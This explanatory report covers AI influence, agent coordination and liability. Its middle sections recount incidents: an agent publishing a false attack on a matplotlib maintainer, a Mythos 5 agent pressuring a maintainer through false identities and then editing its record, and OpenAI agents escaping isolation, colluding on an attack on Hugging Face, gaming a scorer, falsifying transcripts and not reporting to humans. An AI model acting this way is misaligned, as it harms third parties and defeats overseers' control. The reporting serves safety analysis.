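Accurate shared advice can stop a bank run as effectively as a false alarm can start one. Suppose a rumour on social media would lead 11% of the bank's depositors to withdraw. If 30% of these people first ask an assistant, which correctly tells them that the bank is sound, and half of those change their minds, only about 9.4% of depositors withdraw and the bank survives.

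Without the assistant, many depositors would still have seen the same rumour or read the same newspaper, so their mistakes would already have been correlated. An assistant makes matters worse if it replaces a range of sources with one, or if it is less reliable than the source it replaces. An operator can also correct a shared mistake in one place, but a correction made the next morning would be too late to save the bank.

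Varying the advice that assistants give can help avoid correlated mistakes, and is more useful when nobody knows the right answer, as when investors ask whether to sell or scientists ask which hypothesis to test next. It would be a bad idea to vary the answer to every question, because some questions have a known answer. If depositors ask whether the law protects their savings, everyone with the same kind of account should get the same answer, and variety would only mean that some of them were misinformed.

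## What changes when AI systems act on their own?

The assistants in the bank example only respond when asked. An agent, which pursues a goal over many steps without approval of each one, can write to a depositor first, notice that she hasn't withdrawn her money, and write again the next day. Directed control consists of instructing people, observing them, correcting them and penalising refusal, and an agent can do some of these things as well as influence people.

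| Step | Chatbot that waits for users | Agent with memory, tools and money |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Suggests an act to whoever opens the app | Chooses a person and writes first |
| Observe | Knows only what the user reports | Can also check public posts, shared files or delivery records |
| Correct | Only if the user returns | Follows up, using a record of what it told that person before |
| Penalise | Can only express disapproval | Can withhold payment or publish something damaging |

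An operator can also run many copies of an agent. A human organiser can closely supervise only a few people, but an operator could assign one copy to each recruit and have the copies share notes. The operation still needs a source of money and accounts, and anyone can block an unwanted sender.

### Audiences, recruits and other agents

An AI agent can address the public, for example by writing a blog or posting under many names. Its influence then resembles a broadcaster's, because it doesn't choose which readers act on what it writes.

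An agent that recruits or pays particular people comes much closer to directed control. Suppose it hires a courier, tells him where to go, asks for a photograph of the parcel and pays him on delivery. This is directed control, even if the courier never learns that his employer is software, because the agent has chosen who acts and when, and can correct his mistakes.

An agent can also influence other agents by sending them messages or leaving text where they will find it. No person then has to be persuaded, so the fear, doubt or delay that stops most people from acting on what they read may be absent.

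In all these cases, somebody or something else acts on what the agent communicates. But an agent that empties a bank account does the harm itself, without changing anyone's mind. Teaching people to be sceptical wouldn't prevent this, but limiting the agent's access to accounts might.

### Recruits and informers

Being able to write first doesn't remove the main danger of recruiting people for a crime, which is that one of them will report it. Suppose that each person an agent approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of going to the police, and otherwise ignores the message. The chance that it fills a given role before anyone reports it is

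0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2.

If a single report ends the plan, the chance of filling five roles is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If only one person in 1,000 goes to the police, the chance is (0.01/0.011)⁵, or 62%.

An agent can approach far more people than a human organiser can, but this doesn't change the ratio of recruits to informers. The agent only reaches the first recruit, or the first informer, sooner. It would do better if it could continue the plan after a report, for instance by opening a new account when the police closed the old one. Payment could also improve the ratio by making the work look innocent. A driver whom a stranger pays to wait outside a building may not know there is anything to report.

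### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its work. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement for a task labelled as a good first one for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had decided AI agents weren't welcome.

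The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had sent the agent only short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file that defined the agent's character called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

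In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours into that period.

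This record shows that software was running, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time. No outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator has a reason to play down their own part. One commenter on Shambaugh's post suspects that a human was role-playing through the agent, because the attack differed so much from the agent's other blog posts. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't based on a calculation.

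The agent harmed Shambaugh directly by publishing false claims about him, and it also tried to influence what readers thought of him. The attack also looks like a penalty for his refusal. It didn't give the agent control over him, because a penalty can change someone's decision only if they expect it. But it might make other maintainers more reluctant to reject an agent's work.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he recognised the author as an agent, knew how such software worked, and had time to publish his own account. The agent later apologised, but its operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh argues that a human writer risks their reputation by publishing falsehoods, while an anonymous agent, which anyone can copy or edit, has little reputation to lose.

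### Pressure under false identities

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, revealed a more deliberate attempt to influence one person. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

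In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

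The agent had chosen a person, observed the response and followed up, which are most of the elements of directed control. But it had no power over the maintainer, who could refuse without losing anything. The false identities were clearly manipulation, because they misrepresented who wanted the change. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to. The case also fits Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, because the agent planned how the identities would help it complete its task.

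Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action. This isn't an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. One agent took most of these actions in a sustained effort, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had what they needed. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

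It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's conclusion that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves the question open. The answer would help predict how such a model treats people it knows are real, but the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

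Another Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login details in public, along with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them. The agents were working separately, and nobody had arranged for them to communicate.

### What 1,200 agents wrote to one another

The same month, agents at OpenAI communicated on a much larger scale. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave text where other agents could read it, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

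These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

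Many of the agents couldn't solve their tasks by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked.

The agents kept going because of a shared mistake. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they told newcomers so. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day, and much of what they did afterward was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check.

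### Instruction, imitation or a shared aim?

An agent might have joined the attack because another agent told it to, because others were joining, or because it was looking for the same information as the rest. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent reasons from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
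|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Instructions alone explain very little about why the agents joined. Of the 100 agents, 97 aimed to get information about the scorer, so at most three of the 25 with an assignment could have joined without that aim.

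Agents gave one another a great deal of work. One long-running agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The attack's main coordinators were other agents, which divided the participants into specialised groups.

The evidence on imitation is ambiguous. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could succeed. Each newcomer learned at the same moment that others were taking part and that the attack might provide what it was seeking, so either fact could have led it to join. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In that case, the others' example seems at least to have helped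 it set aside an objection.

A shared aim fits the table best, but it didn't necessarily spread through the board. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, with similar tasks and the same imagined obstacle. They might have reacted to the discovery in the same way even without knowing about one another, just as copies of GPT-4o took many users' conversations in the same direction.

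To separate these explanations, researchers could show some copies of the model a board that includes the discovery but no participants, and show other copies a board with many participants but no discovery. If the second group joined at a high rate, imitation would have to be part of the explanation. Nobody can currently run this test on the original model because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.

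The table may contain errors, because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its labels closely and relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. The agents had also falsified parts of the record in at least 7% of the transcripts, though these falsifications were only small tests and were easy to spot.

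OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised the company for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent inquiry. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that while drafting the report, they considered whether treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

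### Orders without pay or punishment

Instructions mattered more when following them went against an agent's own interest. Some experiments on the board could help the other agents only if one agent risked failing its own task. Coordinators assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, often agents with little time left to run.

One volunteer agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the volunteer weighed its remaining time against fairness to the rest and concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

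The recruiting agent chose who should act and when, and it tried to correct a deviation. This counts as directed control under this report's test, even though the agent couldn't pay or punish the volunteer. The agent resembles the bystander who directs cars in a traffic jam, except that the drivers gain from obeying her.

The agents also used rules to restrain one another. An agent could place a "hold" on a shared resource or veto a proposal. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and proceeded when none came. In another, after a team's designated agent stopped responding, a second agent announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then took over the first agent's work.

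Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply. Because so many ordinary participants stopped too, the drop doesn't show whether the rest could have continued without leaders. The agents' messages remained, and after 13 July a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had introduced.

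### Why agents may hesitate less than people

A person asked to commit a crime may be frightened or appalled, or may put off deciding until it is too late. Agents on the OpenAI board showed little sign of this. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. They often wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

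A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered reporting it to a human, and none did. Some noted that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no one to tell, but they didn't look for a way to report it. In the earlier calculation about recruiting people, this means a reporting rate of zero, so a recruiter that kept asking would eventually fill every role, even if only one agent in 100 agreed.

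Copies of one model also change the odds of a plan that needs every participant to comply. Five strangers who each have a 1% chance of complying will almost never all comply if they decide independently. Five copies of a model with the same 1% chance would all comply 1% of the time if they always responded identically. Real copies fall in between, because their circumstances differ and chance affects their answers.

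Agents can also refuse to go along with one another. One declined to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another posted a plan to the board to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the second agent dropped the plan. Warnings can therefore spread among agents the same way as proposals to attack. If a developer succeeds in training a model to refuse and report such proposals, every copy should become more likely to do so.

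The figure of over 90% also comes from a highly selected group of agents that had already spent hours on a board they weren't supposed to use, most of them trying to cheat. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them treat messages from other agents as legitimate requests. An ordinary shopping agent that receives a strange message from another company's agent might ignore it.

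### How agents settle on conventions

On 9 July, an agent on the board created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and told the others, but none of them used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to read easily, and it told the others where to leave replies. The practice spread slowly until another agent looked inside a third mailbox and copied the design for its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

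The agents had an advantage over human strangers in establishing such conventions. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. They suggest that copies of the same model share much of that context from the start. Two copies of a model are also likely to find the same things obvious, so they should have more focal points than two people.

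In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran controlled experiments on how conventions form. They repeatedly paired language-model agents at random. Each agent chose a name from a list and scored points if its partner chose the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to use a single name. Groups could develop a strong preference for particular names even when individual agents had shown none at first. A minority of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention.

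In a reply, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that this game is well known. The models have probably read about it in their training data, so they may be reproducing the expected result instead of arriving at it through interaction. This makes it harder to predict what agents would do in an unfamiliar situation. But agents that have read how to coordinate can still do so in practice, using existing ideas such as mailboxes and signed messages.

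The experiment is also much simpler than most situations in which a convention could do harm. The researchers rewarded the agents for matching names, and no name was better than another. The mailboxes are weaker evidence in one way, because nobody controlled the conditions, but the agents there adopted a convention that no researcher had rewarded.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Humans were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026 because its posts seemed to show agents developing a society of their own. 404 Media found a "huge amount" of activity by humans pretending to be interesting or powerful AI systems. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated that humans accounted for 54% of the activity. He adds that it's unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their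 agents what to write.

Even if agents wrote all the other posts on their own, they would still have been responding to material that people had written or requested. So a striking post about machine consciousness might reflect a person's joke, an agent's reply to it, or a habit learned in training. Moltbook shows that people will connect large numbers of agents to a public forum, but it is poor evidence of what the agents would do without human involvement.

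The OpenAI transcripts are better evidence on this point, because Wijk and colleagues could trace almost every message on the board to the agent that wrote it. No one can do the same for most posts on Moltbook. The operator of MJ Rathbun said the agent had spent time on Moltbook before it attacked Shambaugh, but nobody knows who wrote the posts it read there or whether they influenced it.

### Could swarms of agents manufacture a consensus?

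*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents could make political influence operations much more effective. Each agent would maintain a believable identity for a long time. Together they could join online communities, adapt to people's reactions and create the false impression that many independent people hold the same view. The operator would set the goal and leave the agents to work out the messages and timing.

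The agents on the OpenAI board did some of what this would require, since they divided up tasks, passed on discoveries and took over from one another. But they could test most of their work quickly, because a technical method either worked or didn't. Agents trying to change opinions may never learn whether they succeeded. If a community's views shift after two months of posting, the agents can't easily tell whether they caused the change, so they have much less to learn from.

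A swarm also has to find an audience, which earlier influence operations have struggled to do. Its chances depend partly on the size of the community. If twenty false accounts joined a local forum with 40 regular members, they would make up a third of the group, but they would hardly be noticeable among a million. Small groups may be easier to sway, although their members are more likely to know one another and to ask who the newcomers are.

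The argument in *Science* is a forecast based on what the components can do, and it doesn't measure an actual swarm's effect on voters. In the AISI case, one agent tried the same tactic on a very small scale, using several invented people to create the appearance of support. It failed against a maintainer whose job included checking what strangers proposed. Most members of an online community have no such duty and would rarely have a reason to check whether the people agreeing with one another are real.

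## Who is responsible when nobody gave an order?

An organiser who sends five people to rob a warehouse is responsible for the robbery because she chose them and told them what to do. Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot endorses a million users' grievances and a few of them hurt someone. Each answer may have made no noticeable difference, the users made the final choice, and nobody at the company wanted the result. When an AI agent causes the harm itself, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the company can't point to a user's choice, but it can still say that it didn't intend the harm.

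### Contributions too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current for all thousand victims. When everyone has pressed, every victim is in severe pain, but no single torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Edmonds gives a gentler example in the New Statesman. One person who walks across a fine lawn at night does no visible damage, but the lawn would be ruined if everybody did it.

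Parfit thinks the torturers clearly act wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

The main alternative is to deny that the contributions make no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that some of them must. If no press of the button ever changed how a victim felt, the victim would feel the same after a thousand presses as at the start. A torturer who doesn't know which presses matter is therefore taking a risk with someone else's pain. Suppose a victim notices a change only after every 50 presses, so that the pain rises in 20 steps. Each torturer has a 1 in 50 chance of completing a step, and his expected contribution is

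1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

of the victim's total pain. This is exactly what it would be if the pain rose smoothly.

Kagan's argument seems to excuse a torturer who knows that his press falls in the middle of a step, although he is doing the same thing as the others. It also relies on pain increasing in sharp steps, which it may not do. Parfit's account avoids both problems, but it needs a way to decide which acts belong to the same set.

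Responsibility for harm from chatbots is often easier to think about in terms of risk. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's account does. If each answer had a one in 100 million chance of contributing to a death, it would be odd to blame anyone for a particular answer. But a company whose model gave a billion such answers a day should expect them to contribute to ten deaths daily.

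The company also differs from Parfit's torturers because it decides how every copy of its model behaves. It is like one person pressing all thousand buttons, so we can judge its decision to release the model instead of each answer. Parfit's puzzle applies better to the users whose thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, because each rating had an imperceptible effect on the training. But those users could hardly have known what they were contributing to, which is a good reason not to blame them.

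### Does continued control make a company responsible?

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. The title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for suicides among young men. Goethe couldn't alter the copies he had sold or see how readers were reacting. The developer of an online game can observe players' behaviour and change the rules. An AI company can monitor individual conversations as they happen and update its model for everyone.

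Voinea and colleagues start from a minimal duty of care, under which people are morally responsible for harm that their creation contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce it. A company only has to predict the kind of harm that is likely, not which user will come to harm. Since companies can foresee some kinds of harm and still control their models after release, Voinea and colleagues conclude that these companies are responsible even if they can't control every output.

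Under this argument, a company controls its model but only influences the people who talk to it. The company can correct the model whenever the model deviates from what the company wants, and its responsibility comes from how it uses that control.

A company might reply that users help write the conversations. The paper describes Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, chose his personality and named him Leo. She doesn't believe Leo is real, but says he affects her life in real ways. Voinea and colleagues see such relationships as a kind of make-believe, in which people can have strong feelings about a character they know is fictional.

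Voinea and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to weaken the boundary between fiction and reality. Chatbots remember earlier conversations, flatter users and appear in apps that look like ordinary messaging. A chatbot might tell a user that it missed them yesterday. They call this "leaky" fiction, and think it makes some users, especially children and teenagers, less able to keep the fiction separate from their lives.

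This answer works better for some users than for others. Ayrin seems to know what she is talking to, so the design has not obviously undermined her judgement. Someone who asks whether a bank is safe isn't pretending anything, yet foreseeability and control still give the company a duty, so the argument may not need the comparison with fiction.

A user and a company can both be responsible for the same harm, so the user's choice doesn't necessarily remove the company's responsibility. If a chatbot honestly explains the risks of leaving a job and the user leaves anyway, the decision is mainly theirs. But if the chatbot flatters them and omits the risks, the company shares the responsibility, because the manipulation weakened the judgement that would normally make the choice the user's own.

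A user's consent matters even less when somebody else is hurt. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits claim that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg could not have accepted the risks of using ChatGPT on her behalf, even if he had freely accepted all of them for himself.

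A company might try to escape responsibility by not monitoring its users and then claiming that it foresaw no harm. Voinea and colleagues reply that prudent companies can anticipate some harms without monitoring. A company that publishes a model's weights can't correct the copies other people run, so on this argument it should take more care before publishing them. In either case, someone has to show that the model contributed to harm, which is difficult when the harm is a small increase in something that already happens.

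### What the law requires

Laws on harmful influence differ mainly in whether someone must have intended harm and whether harm must already have happened.

| Legal route | Is intent required? | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement in the United States | Yes | No, but lawbreaking must be imminent and likely |
| Incitement to genocide in international law | Yes | No |
| Negligence in the United States | No, carelessness is enough | Yes |
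| Strict product liability in the United States | No | Yes |
| The EU's ban on manipulative AI | No, the effect can be enough | No, but significant harm must be reasonably likely |

### Incitement and the Rwandan media trial

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of revenge at a filmed rally. The court held that the government can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court applied this test to a protester who had said the crowd would take the street later. It overturned his conviction because he had not addressed anyone in particular and "later" was not imminent.

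A chatbot that makes many users slightly more likely to commit a crime would rarely meet this test. Its operator usually doesn't want any crime, and users who act may do so weeks later. Any particular user may be very unlikely to act, even if someone among 100 million users almost certainly will. A chatbot that urged one man to attack his neighbour tonight would come closer, although a prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended the attack.

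The Rwandan media trial shows that a court can convict someone for broadcasting to people he never met. In 2003, an international tribunal convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor of crimes that included direct and public incitement to commit genocide. In 2007, the appeal judges overturned many of the convictions, including Barayagwiza's for the radio broadcasts. They upheld Nahimana's incitement conviction only for broadcasts after the genocide began on 6 April 1994, and reduced his sentence from life to 30 years.

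The appeal judges held Nahimana responsible as a superior who could have stopped the station's journalists and didn't. Part of the evidence was that he had intervened to stop them from attacking UN peacekeepers on air. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that the broadcasts caused killings, because incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it.

The reasoning about Nahimana and the argument of Voinea and colleagues both base responsibility on a failure to use continuing control. But RTLM's journalists openly called for killing and meant it. A company that fails to correct a sycophantic model isn't tolerating anything comparable, and it may be that none of its employees share the model's apparent enthusiasm for a user's plan.

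### Suing the maker of a chatbot

In the United States, people who say that a chatbot harmed them or a relative have mostly sued its maker for selling a dangerous product. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for injuries caused by a defective design even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it is liable for failing to take that care. Neither claim requires intent, and both concern decisions that affect every user, so they suit cases of diffuse influence much better than incitement does.

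The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

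The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covered the chatbot's output. The Daily Journal reports that Conway wrote she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. According to Futurism, she thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Because the ruling came at an early stage, they could still offer a better explanation.

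Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated it as one, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Her order treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify this way because it results from a company's training choices, but users encounter it as opinions about their marriages or business plans.

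No court will resolve these questions in Garcia's case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Damages are a weaker deterrent for a company that may fail before it has to pay them.

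Another case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at the age of 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, brought it against OpenAI in 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users. It brings both claims under strict liability and negligence. The Raines say that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

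OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product. The dispute is largely about what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. Both sides could be describing the conversations accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and encourage despair in another.

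In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and paused all 12 until a single judge could be assigned to manage them. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have produced a verdict.

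OpenAI disputes the basis of such claims in other courts too. In October 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

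### When statistics can't prove an individual case

Lawsuits can miss harm that is large in total. In a US civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose again that a chatbot raises the weekly rate of psychotic or manic episodes among its users from 0.06% to 0.07%, and that it prevents none. For any one user who has an episode, the probability that the chatbot was responsible is

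(0.07 − 0.06)/0.07 = 1/7, or about 14%.

On these statistics alone, none of these users could win, because the figure rises above 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. Transcripts can strengthen an individual case, for instance by showing that a delusion first appeared in something the chatbot wrote. But people whom the chatbot influenced slightly over many weeks may have no such evidence.

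Consumer protection laws often let state governments act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving what caused each person's injury. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The states still have to prove these allegations.

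Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for harm. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, expect plaintiffs to argue that companies failed to warn users and withheld information, as in cases against social media companies. A company that measures a risk and keeps the result secret gives plaintiffs evidence for these claims. It could reduce its legal exposure by publishing the result or by never measuring the risk.

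### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

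The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the phrase "aim or effect" suggests that intent is not necessary. Under the Act's introductory recitals, a company need not have intended the significant harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission also read the ban as covering manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. The ban could therefore cover sycophancy learned from user ratings.

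The other conditions in Article 5 exclude much of the influence that experiments have measured. The shopkeeper's chatbot praises his insight into people and doesn't mention the faulty till. If he dismisses an honest employee as a result, the chatbot has impaired his judgement and changed his decision, so the remaining question is whether the employee's loss counts as significant harm. If he only becomes more suspicious, Article 5 doesn't apply, because his behaviour hasn't changed. A slight political slant in history summaries would probably be excluded for the same reason.

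The ban's treatment of rare harms is less clear. If a technique has a one in a million chance of leading each user to serious injury, injury is unlikely for any particular person but almost certain for someone among a billion users. The wording about groups of people gives regulators some basis for considering the whole user population, but European courts have not yet decided whether that reading is correct.

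The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, for developers of the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter defines the risk as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

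Companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate their models before release, reduce risks they consider unacceptable, monitor the models afterwards and report serious incidents. This covers more cases of diffuse influence than Article 5 does, because companies have to act before anyone can identify a victim. But the word "strategic" fits a planned campaign better than accidental flattery. Companies also have to look for other large risks to public health or society, which might include accidental influence.

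### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during continuing use that they aren't talking to a human. California requires operators to disclose this if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break.

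These rules address known dangers, but the reminders may achieve little. Ayrin already knew that Leo wasn't real, and in experiments, labelling text as AI-written made little difference to how much it persuaded people. From July 2027, California operators will also have to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. The figures will be useful, but the Raine case shows their limits. A chatbot that referred one user 100 times would look diligent in such a report, regardless of what else it wrote to him.

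### Duties that fit diffuse influence

If a company is responsible because it can foresee and control its system's effects, it should do both. It can release new versions in stages, measure their effects across its users, withdraw a version that does harm, and let outsiders check its findings.

A large company can easily release a new version in stages, because a trial needs only a small share of its users. A trial that could detect a 10% increase in cases of psychosis or mania would give the new version to about 2.35 million people, or 0.2% of ChatGPT's users. If the new version were that much worse, the trial would cause about 160 extra cases in a week, compared with 84,000 if everyone received it. Running a trial that might make people ill is uncomfortable, but skipping the trial exposes every user to the same risk.

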